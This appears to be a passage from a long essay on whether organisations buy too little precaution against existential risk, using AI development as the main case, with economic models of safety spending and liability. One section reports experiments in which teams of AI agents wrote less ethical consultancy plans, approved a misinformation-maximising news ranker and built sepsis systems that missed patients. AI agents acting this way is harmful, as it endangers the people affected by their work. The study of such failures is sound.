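The dilemma need not be rare. If each director independently has a 60% chance of saying yes to each question, a board of three will face it about 12% of the time. With 101 voters the figure is about 96%, because around 60% of them say yes to each question but only around 36% say yes to both. Real votes are less independent, because directors talk to one another and those who take a hazard seriously may be more likely to believe in the remedy. This makes the dilemma less common. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) acknowledges that it is unclear how much the problem matters in practice, and in most companies managers settle safety questions anyway. The dilemma is a good reason to think that a company can have a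 position of its own, but it is weak evidence that companies underinvest.

### Corporations compared with superintelligences

If companies can be agents, they might serve as a model for more powerful agents. Katja Grace, who ran the online reading group on Bostrom's book, found his threshold for calling a collective superintelligent strange. It is defined relative to present systems, so it rises as society improves, and Bostrom remarks that humanity today might approach superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. Grace doubted that such a threshold would be much use in an argument. If something special happens when a machine reaches a certain level of intelligence, she would expect something similar when an organisation reaches that level.

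The analogy with society works only if superintelligence is measured against a fixed baseline. Today's society can do most economically valuable tasks, but it is not a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense because it cannot far exceed itself. Compared with Stone Age humanity, it is enormously more capable, and within the last century it has built weapons that could destroy its own civilisation. It has not yet destroyed itself, but it has had these weapons for only about eighty years.

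In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, compares the two property by property. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can share the work. But if a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at Go in 2010, it would have picked its strongest player and done little better than that person. The chess champion Garry Kasparov likewise beat a large crowd of people who chose their moves together over the internet. AISafety.info, a site that answers questions about AI risk, similarly argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have discovered general relativity.

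Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee and often worse than their chief executive. They also do not make full use of what their staff know. Very few have set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on how projects will turn out, and he suspects this is because the results embarrass overconfident managers. This weakness makes Bostrom's story plausible.

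But Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect some caution, which is that companies consist of people. He observes that even a tobacco company's staff might object to being turned into paperclips, as in the standard example of a superintelligent machine with a trivial goal. He can imagine a board manoeuvring itself into destroying everyone, including its own members, but he thinks companies seldom act against the personal interests of all their directors, employees and owners. This argument is stronger for a plan that would certainly kill them than for one that carries a small risk.

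Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, takes a similar view. He considers companies more or less agents, with real goals that differ somewhat from their stated ones, and thinks they are superhuman in some respects and slow or mediocre in others. He also points out that a company can ask many people for a plan and choose the best, but each additional person improves the result by less. If ideas average 100 in quality with a standard deviation of 20, the best of 100 independent ideas will average about 150, and the best of 1,000 only about 165.

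Even that much improvement requires somebody in charge to recognise the best idea. Managers can, as a last resort, test a rocket design by building it and seeing whether it works, but they cannot test a precaution against an unprecedented catastrophe this way. A large staff may well come up with an excellent safeguard, and the board may still choose a poor one or none.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a forum post, rates organisations more highly. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute concerned with AI risk, had told its author that no organisation is better than people at everything people do, such as composing music. The post replies that we should judge an organisation only on skills relevant to its goals. That seems fair, since an oil company has no need to compose music. But it also means that a company whose goals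 don't include preventing human extinction can be hopeless at preventing it and still count as highly intelligent.

### What would better coordination fix?

Bostrom stipulates that his organisation is well coordinated, so its departments do not each wait for another to pay for a safeguard. If poor coordination explains society's record on existential risk, that record would look the same whether unified organisations were wise or foolish, so it is weak evidence about his organisation. It is stronger evidence about real organisations, because a real company has departments that guard their budgets, managers who look after their careers, and rivals.

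Misjudgment and indifference would remain, because coordination ensures that an organisation acts on its beliefs and values but does not make them good. A world government that controlled all 190 budgets would refuse to fund the $5 billion safeguard if it thought the danger was a tenth as likely as it really is, since the benefit would then look like $1.9 billion instead of $19 billion. It would also refuse if it judged the danger correctly but cared about only a quarter of the countries, since it would then count a benefit of $4.75 billion.

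Unity also makes a single mistake more serious. Suppose ten governments each have an independent 30% chance of overlooking a danger, and any one that notices it is able and willing to pay to protect everybody, for example by deflecting an asteroid. The world then goes unprotected only if all ten overlook the danger, a chance of about six in a million. A single world government with the same chance of error would leave the world unprotected 30% of the time.

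But if the danger is an experiment that any one of the ten governments could carry out, a world government is safer. The chance that at least one of the ten overlooks the danger and goes ahead is 97%, compared with 30% for a world government. Most dangerous technologies resemble this experiment, so a world government probably helps on balance.

### Organisations made of AI agents

Researchers can now build organisations from copies of one AI model. The copies have nearly the same values, and they have no careers or departmental budgets to protect. If neglect came only from conflicting interests, such organisations should be about as careful as a single copy.

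In the simplest experiments, the copies just talk to each other. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to rate how acceptable it was to harm someone for the greater good. Each model answered alone, then in groups of two or three copies that discussed the case over several rounds. When a dilemma called for direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, the odds of a more accepting rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. When the harm was indirect, the group and solo ratings did not differ significantly.

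So a group of identical models can reach a different judgement from the one its members reach alone, much as List and Pettit would expect, though here the members' own judgements also changed. This shift could increase or reduce precaution. An organisation that is readier to sacrifice a few people for the many might take drastic measures against extinction, or it might accept a dangerous project because the benefits are large. Two position papers or preprints also give reasons not to infer a group's behaviour from that of its members. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing the order in which agents speak can change the outcome greatly, even if every agent has the same ethical instructions, and *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes aligned agents that became fixated on group harmony.

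In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents roles in organisations. Most of the team work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In ten tasks, a client asked a consultancy for a plan, such as how a regional bank could increase its profits. The researchers based each task on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company for harming the public. Agents with different roles emailed one another, and one of them wrote the plan. For comparison, a single agent simulated a discussion among the same roles and then wrote a plan.

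Two more tasks involved programming, and in both, better business results meant more harm. In one, the agents built a system to recommend news articles, using data in which false stories tended to attract more readers. In the other, they built a system to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

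The organisations were better at business and worse at avoiding harm. With Claude Opus 4.1, the consultancies scored 0.55 higher than single agents for business value and 0.48 lower for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. The researchers measured ethics against the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. On the sepsis task, the organisations scored 0.16 higher on cost and 0.15 lower on safety. Single agents refused more of the consultancy requests, but refusals explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap. An AI model did the main grading, but human raters who did not know which proposals came from organisations also gave those proposals lower ethics scores, 0.38 on average against 0.72 for single agents.

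Judging by the transcripts, this happened partly because managers divided the work into narrow tasks. Agents who were busy with financial projections or web searches did not think about ethics, whereas a single agent had the whole problem in front of it. Some agents did raise concerns, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a ranking that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent approved it, even though it had written a more balanced method of its own.

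The gap varied widely between models. With Claude Opus 4.5 it almost vanished on the consultancy and sepsis tasks, but it was as large as before on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two OpenAI models, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics in either arrangement and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. Organisations of AI agents are therefore not always less careful than their members, and a better model sometimes solves the problem.

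A follow-up makes it harder to rely on better models. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) repeated the two programming tasks with five Claude models, comparing one programmer agent with a team of eight programmers and a project manager. They asked for a sepsis system that would catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No system could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would reach 95%, would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

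More capable models did not consistently form more careless teams. Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, built systems that caught fewer cases than those built by a single Mythos agent, a difference of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weakest models. But on the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

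Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to somebody else. An AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished system on real data, noticed that it was failing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams generally did these things less than single agents did. When the researchers accounted for these behaviours, the single agents' advantage across the five models shrank from 24 percentage points to 4. The behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task.

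Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents. It also worked on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, for which it closed only part of the gap.

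These experiments concern ordinary harms, almost all the clear results come from one company's models, and the researchers chose tasks in which safety and business conflict. They also treat the single agent's choice as the right one, which is debatable when the goals are incompatible. But the experiments do show that dividing the work can make an organisation less careful than its members, even when it has no rivals and its members share interests and values.

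Bostrom could reply that an organisation that loses track of a goal all its members share is not well coordinated, so the experiments do not apply to the kind of organisation he describes. That is fair under his definition, but in practice people judge coordination mainly by results, and the consultancies that dropped their ethical concerns produced the better business plans. A client comparing them with a single agent on business value alone would have concluded that they were very well run.

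## How much precaution would be worth paying for?

To put a price on precaution, economists usually begin with what people will pay to make their own deaths slightly less likely. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 for a device that lowers their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the devices would prevent one death on average. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. (It is not the price of any particular life. Hardly anyone would sell theirs for $10 million.)

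Government agencies estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing the choices they make about such risks. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the examples of bicycle helmets, smoke alarms and the higher wages employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

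Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that, at $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. GDP per head in the United States is about $85,000, so by this benchmark Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove a 1% chance that everyone dies. This is a large sum, but the risk is to the rest of a person's life, which for the average American is about 40 years. Spread over 20 years, the payment comes to about 6% of income a year.

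The $100,000 figure is probably a little high. Agencies derive the value of a statistical life from tiny risks and small payments. As people give up more of their income, each remaining dollar matters more to them, so they may not pay 100 times as much to avoid a risk 100 times as large.

### Jones's model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares AI with Covid-19. The disease killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened, and Americans cut back their activity enough to reduce GDP by nearly 4%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones admits that the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. People who stayed at home were also protecting themselves, whereas AI safety research protects everyone, including those who don't pay for it.

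In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction, which comes due in about ten years. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do them more good as consumption. That gives the condition

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income that goes on precaution, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of the person's remaining life as a multiple of their consumption. The remaining term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a 1% risk and a low guess of 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

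For a fuller answer, Jones has to assume how much spending would reduce the risk. In his baseline, spending could remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best plan is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows the results when he changes one assumption at a time.

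| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

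He also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between zero and 2%. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP. About two-thirds of the runs gave at least 1%, but a third gave zero. The answer is zero when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, either lowering the risk to 0.1% or making the spending five times less effective brings the answer to zero.

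These shares look too high by the benchmark Jones starts from. With GDP at $85,000 a person, spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. That lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The likely cause, in the March 2025 version, is a mismatch of units. The calculation values a life at 180 times consumption over a whole ten-year period, when it should use 180 times a single year's consumption.

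With the units matched, the first dollar of spending in the baseline buys about 41 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is nothing. The rough estimate of 1.8% falls to 0.18% a year. But if the risk is 5% instead of 1%, the first dollar buys about two dollars' worth of safety, and heavy spending makes sense again. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though not all of that risk falls within ten years. His conclusion therefore holds if the risk is several per cent, or if spending reduces it more effectively than he assumes.

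### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a specific package of precautions would pass the test that the US government already applies to road safety and pollution rules. They avoid the argument that future generations make extinction overwhelmingly bad, because they think it would require too much of governments. A government that acted on it would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office.

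A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least five billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from an engineered pandemic, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together these imply at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe over the century, or about 1.85% a decade. An American's chance of dying in one within the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

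The package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that would monitor wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control measures and research on AI safety. It would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money is for pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI. Shulman and Thornley assume the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit arrives later than the cost, so they discount it at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

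They chose most of these figures to be unfavourable to the package. They used the lowest official value of a life and the highest official discount rate, and gave no weight to foreigners. With the main official value of a life, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, which they think more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk. The package would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or prevented one catastrophe in every 1,600 decades like this one. Shulman and Thornley estimate a reduction of 0.1 points. To defend this, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. That seems plausible, but it rests on judgement rather than measurement.

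The evidence for the pandemic measures is stronger. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad happen about once a century. Cutting the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. AI safety research has no comparable record from which to estimate its benefit.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that even a low risk of catastrophe from AI justifies substantial spending on safety. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for humanity whether to develop AI that can do all economically valuable work. They find that if the planner cannot eliminate the risk of extinction, it may be better not to build the AI at all. This result depends on how much people would gain from becoming far richer, and it can reverse if there is no upper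 limit to the gain.

### Trading extinction risk for growth

Jones (2023) examines that assumption in *The A.I. Dilemma*, published the following year in *American Economic Review: Insights*. Jones asks how long society should keep using AI if it makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of killing everyone.

A year of life is currently worth about six times what an American consumes in a year. If each additional year of AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, it is worth continuing until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption improves wellbeing by the same amount, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings the cumulative risk of extinction to one in three. If extra consumption loses its value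 faster, so that wellbeing can never rise above a certain ceiling, society should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption would be 57% higher and the cumulative risk would be 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop immediately in both cases.

In another version of the model, the risk comes all at once when society adopts the AI. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting, first if AI only raises growth to 10%, and then if it also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. Economists use γ (gamma) to measure how fast extra consumption loses its value, and a higher γ means a faster loss.

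| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

People who are already comfortable gain little from being richer, so with a γ of 2 or 3 they should not risk much for growth alone. They should risk far more for a longer life, which is valuable to them for the same reason that avoiding extinction is. Jones doubts the results for γ near 1. With a γ of exactly 1, a society offered infinite consumption should accept any chance of extinction short of certainty, which he finds unappealing.

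Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If γ is 2 and AI immediately brings unlimited consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% when people live no longer. When AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations benefit from longer lives too. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* and shows that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

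Jones's calculation compares using the AI as it is with not using it, and he notes that it leaves out investment in safety. Someone could accept a 29% risk to get AI and still be willing to pay a great deal to reduce that risk to 28%. The better life would be after a successful launch, the more a failed launch would destroy, and the more it is worth paying to prevent one.

### Waiting costs lives too

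Delay is also a precaution, and it is harder to justify if AI would save many people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence might cure ageing and most disease.

His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they would live another 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence then increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

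The choice is less stark if people can wait while researchers make the AI safer. Suppose the risk is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of the people now alive would die in that year, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of benefiting from the launch, so the expected loss from waiting is about equal to the gain. Under Bostrom's formula, it is best to launch at once if the starting risk is 5%, and to wait about nine years if it is 50%, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 19%.

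He adds that the best delay usually becomes longer if people care less about the distant future, because centuries of extra life count for less. A better quality of life after the launch generally makes it shorter. He also says safety research may progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, in which case it is most useful to wait just before deployment, often for a few months or years. Safety tests also help if the decision-maker is willing to postpone the launch when the results are bad.

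Bostrom leaves out future generations, and counting them would change the answer. By his own account, he showed in 2003 that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk. But Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching AGI against the other catastrophes that could happen during a delay, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

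People alive today also have interests beyond the number of years they live. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The reply was that people also want their parents to live, which is a reason to hurry.

As with Jones's earlier paper, none of this is an argument against paying for safety. If a successful launch would give everyone 1,400 years, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 14 years of life per person, compared with less than five months if people had only 40 years to lose. Bostrom's assumptions increase the harm from delay, but they also make research that lowers risk without causing delay about 35 times as valuable.

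### Current spending and what it buys

Governments and philanthropists spend little on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley call $20 million in 2023 grants from the US National Science Foundation a promising step. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety, and the British government's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for work on alignment. No official body tracks the total. But if these three programmes made up only a twenty-fifth of all government and philanthropic funding for AI safety, that funding would come to about $2 billion, excluding spending by AI companies, or less than 0.01% of American GDP.

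Jones's rough estimate, with the units corrected, implies spending about $50 billion a year for the United States alone. Pandemics draw larger funding requests than AI, and perhaps more actual funding. In its budget for 2023, the Biden administration asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for biological threats.

The gap does not prove that governments are spending too little, because the benefit depends on what the next dollar achieves. If a life is valued at $10 million, a billion dollars is well spent if it saves 100 Americans on average, which requires lowering the chance that everyone dies by about one in 3.3 million. Jones's baseline implies that a billion dollars would lower it by only one in eight million, or about $24 million for each American life saved. Shulman and Thornley's package would save a life for about $2.2 million. The estimates differ by a factor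 of 11, and no experiment can show which is closer to the truth.

It matters even more whose lives are counted. If the American government valued each of the world's eight billion people at $10 million, a billion dollars would be worth spending to lower the risk by at least one in 80 million. Jones's baseline easily meets that threshold, but it falls short of the threshold based on American lives alone.

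The probability of catastrophe is just as uncertain. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that AI researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions changed slightly. Sceptics such as Pinker think the whole scenario is confused. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

Some precautions might increase the risk. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause in AI development could backfire. For example, it might move the work to less careful countries or to the military, or come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Safety research has fewer obvious drawbacks, so the case for spending more on it is stronger than the case for a long delay.

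## Would an organisation whose own people could die still buy too little precaution?

A company whose technology could kill everyone has a reason to be careful even without government intervention, because its directors, staff and shareholders would die too. Executives can often avoid the pollution their company causes by living elsewhere, but they could not escape extinction that way. On this view, a company that understands the danger will take precautions to protect itself, and those precautions will also protect everyone else.

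The risk of dying gives people inside a company a real motive to take precautions, and for some of them that motive is very strong. Whether it is strong enough to make the company buy adequate precaution depends on what safety costs, who pays for it and how many other people it protects.

### The private optimum and the social optimum

Economists usually assume that a sensible decision-maker tries to minimise the sum of two costs, the money spent on care and the expected loss from accidents. Shavell (1986) uses the standard version in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. If x is the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident and L the loss, the best level of care minimises x + p(x)L.

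To get an answer in dollars, one also has to say how fast the risk falls. Suppose that equal amounts of spending always cut it by equal proportions:

p(x) = p₀ × exp(−x/k)

Here p₀ is the risk without any precautions, and k measures how expensive safety is. Spending about 0.7k halves the risk, and spending the same again halves what is left. An extra dollar reduces the expected loss by p(x)L/k dollars. It is worth spending if that comes to more than a dollar, so the decision-maker should stop when p(x)L/k = 1. Solving for x gives

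x = k × ln(p₀L/k)

If p₀L is smaller than k, even the first dollar is a waste, and the best amount is zero.

Suppose a project has a 1% risk of killing everyone, and k is $1 billion. Nobody knows the true figure for any real technology. A company worth $1 trillion that counts only the loss of that value should spend $2.3 billion, which leaves a risk of 0.1%. A planner who counts all eight billion people alive, and values each life at $1 million, faces a loss of $8 quadrillion. That value per life is well below the official American figure because most people are much poorer than Americans. The planner should spend $11.3 billion, which leaves a risk of about 1 in 8 million.

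The company's $2.3 billion is the private optimum, the best amount for the organisation. The planner's $11.3 billion is the social optimum, the best amount for everyone affected. They differ because most of the harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Spending the extra $9 billion would avoid about eight million expected deaths, at roughly $1,100 each. Yet the company has made no mistake by its own standards, and neither did the $10 billion company that turned down extra testing.

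The risk that remains at the optimum is k/L, whatever the starting risk. If the project began with a 10% risk instead of 1%, the company would spend $4.6 billion and still end up at 0.1%. If the company grew to be worth $10 trillion, it would reduce the risk to 0.01%. Success makes a company more careful in this model because it has more to lose. But a capable organisation may also work on stranger hazards that are harder to make safe. If k is $20 billion, the $1 trillion company spends nothing and accepts the whole 1% risk, while the planner spends $166 billion.

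Spending may also be unable to remove some of the risk. In the baseline of Jones's model, it could remove at most half. With that limit and k again at $1 billion, the company leaves a total risk of about 0.6% and the planner leaves 0.5%, so more spending by the company would hardly help. They disagree more about whether to start the project. The planner counts a 0.5% risk as an expected loss of $40 trillion, and would start the project only if it brought the world at least that much benefit. The company counts an expected loss of about $6 billion.

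### What the leaders' own lives add

So far, the loss L has included only the company's market value. The simplest way to account for its leaders' deaths is to add the value they place on their own lives. Ten directors who each value their life at $10 million would raise L by $100 million, or 0.01%, and the best spending would rise by only $100,000.

This makes self-preservation look far weaker than it is, because directors mostly pay for precautions with other people's money. A director who owns a millionth of the company bears $1,000 of the cost of a $1 billion safety programme but gets the full benefit of the reduced risk to her life. If she owns a share s of a company worth W and values her life at V, she wants to minimise sx + p(x)(sW + V). Dividing by s shows that she will choose as if the loss were W + V/s. If she values her life at r times the value of her shares, that loss is W(1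 + r).

| Value of her life compared with her shares | Spending she would choose | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| She counts only her shares | $2.3 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Equal | $3.0 billion | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 times | $4.7 billion | 1 in 11,000 |
| 100 times | $6.9 billion | 1 in 101,000 |
| 8,000 times | $11.3 billion | 1 in 8 million |

A ratio of 100 is believable even for a very rich founder. She would give up 1% of her shares to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death. A founder with this ratio would close about half of the spending gap, which is a serious point in favour of the objection. But her company would still leave about 79,000 expected deaths, compared with 1,000 at the social optimum. Hardly any founder would match the planner, because that would require giving up 80% of her shares to avoid the same risk.

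People with small stakes easily reach the planner's figure. If everyone alive owned an equal share of the company, each share would be worth $125, and a life valued at $1 million is worth 8,000 times that. An engineer on a fixed salary with no shares would want even more precaution than the planner. So self-preservation closes the gap when the people who control the budget bear almost none of the cost. In most companies, though, the people with the largest stakes have the most control, and a bonus or a career also gives someone a stake.

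Leaders may also gain far more than other people if the project succeeds. A larger prize justifies more spending on safety, but it is also a reason not to delay or abandon the project. Suppose success would add a fraction g to the value of someone's remaining life, and failure would end it. Going ahead is a good bet for that person if the risk is below g/(1 + g). For a founder whose wealth and fame would make life 10% better, the limit is about 9%. For someone whose life would improve by 1%, it is about 1%. If the real risk is 5%, the founder should go ahead and the other person should want her to stop, although both have a life to lose. (A founder who thinks that someone else will build it anyway has even less reason to stop.)

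If success would bring everyone similar gains, such as the centuries of extra life that Bostrom considers, the founder's interests are much closer to everyone else's. Self-preservation is then a better guide to how much precaution to take, at least for people now alive.

Fear of death gives an organisation's leaders no reason to guard against some kinds of existential catastrophe. An event can permanently destroy humanity's potential without killing any of them, and in a lasting dictatorship they might be the dictators. A catastrophe might also come after they have died of old age. And if AI systems did most of the organisation's work, fewer people inside it would be in a position to object out of fear for their own lives.

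### Safety as a public good

The eight billion people outside the company could in principle pay it to do more, since the extra $9 billion comes to little more than a dollar each. They won't, for the same reason that none of the 190 countries bought the safeguard they all needed. Protection from extinction is a public good, which means people benefit whether or not they contribute, and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else.

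Governments can collect the money through taxes, and a large country has much more reason to pay than a company. If a government counted its 340 million residents at $1 million each, it would spend $8.1 billion and leave a risk of 1 in 340,000. That is most of the way to the social optimum, because in this model the first few billion dollars remove most of the risk. But once the government had paid, the company would gain only about a third of a cent from each further dollar, so it would contribute nothing. Public money can therefore replace private precaution instead of adding to it, at least for research that anyone could fund. For precautions that only the company can take, such as delaying its own launch, a government has to use rules or payments.

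Bostrom made the public-good argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) and added that the benefits extend across generations as well as borders. Even a world government would capture only a small part of these benefits if it served only people now alive. Future people would gladly pay us a great deal to be more careful, but they have no way to pay us.

This matters for the organisation in *Superintelligence*, because even if it included everyone alive, it would still exclude unborn people. In the model, counting 10³⁵ future lives at $1 million each raises the best level of spending to $69 billion. That figure is surprisingly low because the formula assumes that every $700 million halves the risk, no matter how low the risk already is, which no real safety programme could achieve. If halving the risk gets more expensive as the risk falls, future people would have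 reason to want much more spending, or a long delay.

### Why the threat of a lawsuit adds so little

Courts deal with most externalities by making people pay for the harm they cause. If a company had to pay for every death, its loss would equal the planner's and it would choose the social optimum, but only if it could afford to pay.

In law, a party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages it owes. Shavell gives the example of a person with assets of $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. An accident can cost that person only $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on their behaviour. He also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may invest too little in making the plant safe, and it may build the plant when it would be better not to.

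How much this matters depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. In Shavell's model, companies with very few assets then take no care, and care rises with assets. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so even a company that could not pay in full may have enough reason to meet the standard. With the risk formula used above and a standard set at the social optimum, complying is cheaper for a company whose assets cover at least 37% of the harm.

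Liability helps with an oil spill or a large fire, but not with extinction. A company worth $1 trillion could pay only about one eight-thousandth of what it would owe. More fundamentally, extinction would destroy everything the company owns, so a lawsuit could not add to its loss, and no plaintiffs, heirs or judges would be alive to bring or hear one. Weil makes the same point about catastrophes that people survive, arguing in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from events so large that compensation would be impossible.

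Limited liability further reduces how much the owners can lose. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and a parent company can usually lose only what it has put into a subsidiary. Suppose the $1 trillion company moves a dangerous project into a subsidiary with $10 billion of assets, and the worst accident would cause enormous damage but the parent would survive. A 1% risk of losing the $10 billion is an expected loss of $100 million. With k at $1 billion, the first dollar spent on precaution reduces the owners' expected loss by ten cents, so they do best to spend nothing.

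### What companies did when their liability fell

Real companies might ignore this arithmetic because they care about their reputations or their managers are decent people. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) tested whether they do, using a change in American law that reduced parent companies' liability.

Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, after chemicals leaking from an old dump forced hundreds of families from their homes at Love Canal in New York State. The law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million. Subsidiaries sometimes go bankrupt instead of paying, and courts in different parts of the country disagreed about when the parent company had to pay. Some held a parent responsible if it controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected both standards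 and held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it runs the polluting plant itself.

The ruling changed the law in the regions that had used the broader tests and made little difference elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two kinds of region before and after the ruling, using records from 6,953 parent companies. They also matched plants with the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, so that a change in one company's policy or in demand for one chemical would not distort the result.

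Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste onto land than the others. They made 15–17% fewer of the changes to equipment and production methods that reduce waste, but did not produce more goods or employ noticeably more people. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, whose debts a parent might otherwise have had to pay. It was also stronger where executives' pay rewarded risk-taking. Investors seem to have recognised the value of the protection, because shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time of the Supreme Court hearing.

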